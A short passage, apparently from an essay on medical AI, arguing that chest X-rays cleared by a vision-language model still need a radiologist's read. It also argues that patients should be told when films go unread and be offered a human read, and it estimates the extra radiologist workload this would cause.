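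The case for leaving exams unread is reasonable in breast screening, where programs can count interval cancers and compare sites. It is much weaker for a VLM that reads chest X-rays, because few hospitals track missed pneumonias and a report can contain dozens of findings. Until a hospital can measure those misses, a radiologist should read the cleared films, even if later the same day.

A hospital that leaves films unread should tell patients and let them ask for a human read. In the worked example, if a quarter of the patients with cleared films asked for one, radiologists would read about 25 more films a day, which would take roughly two hours.
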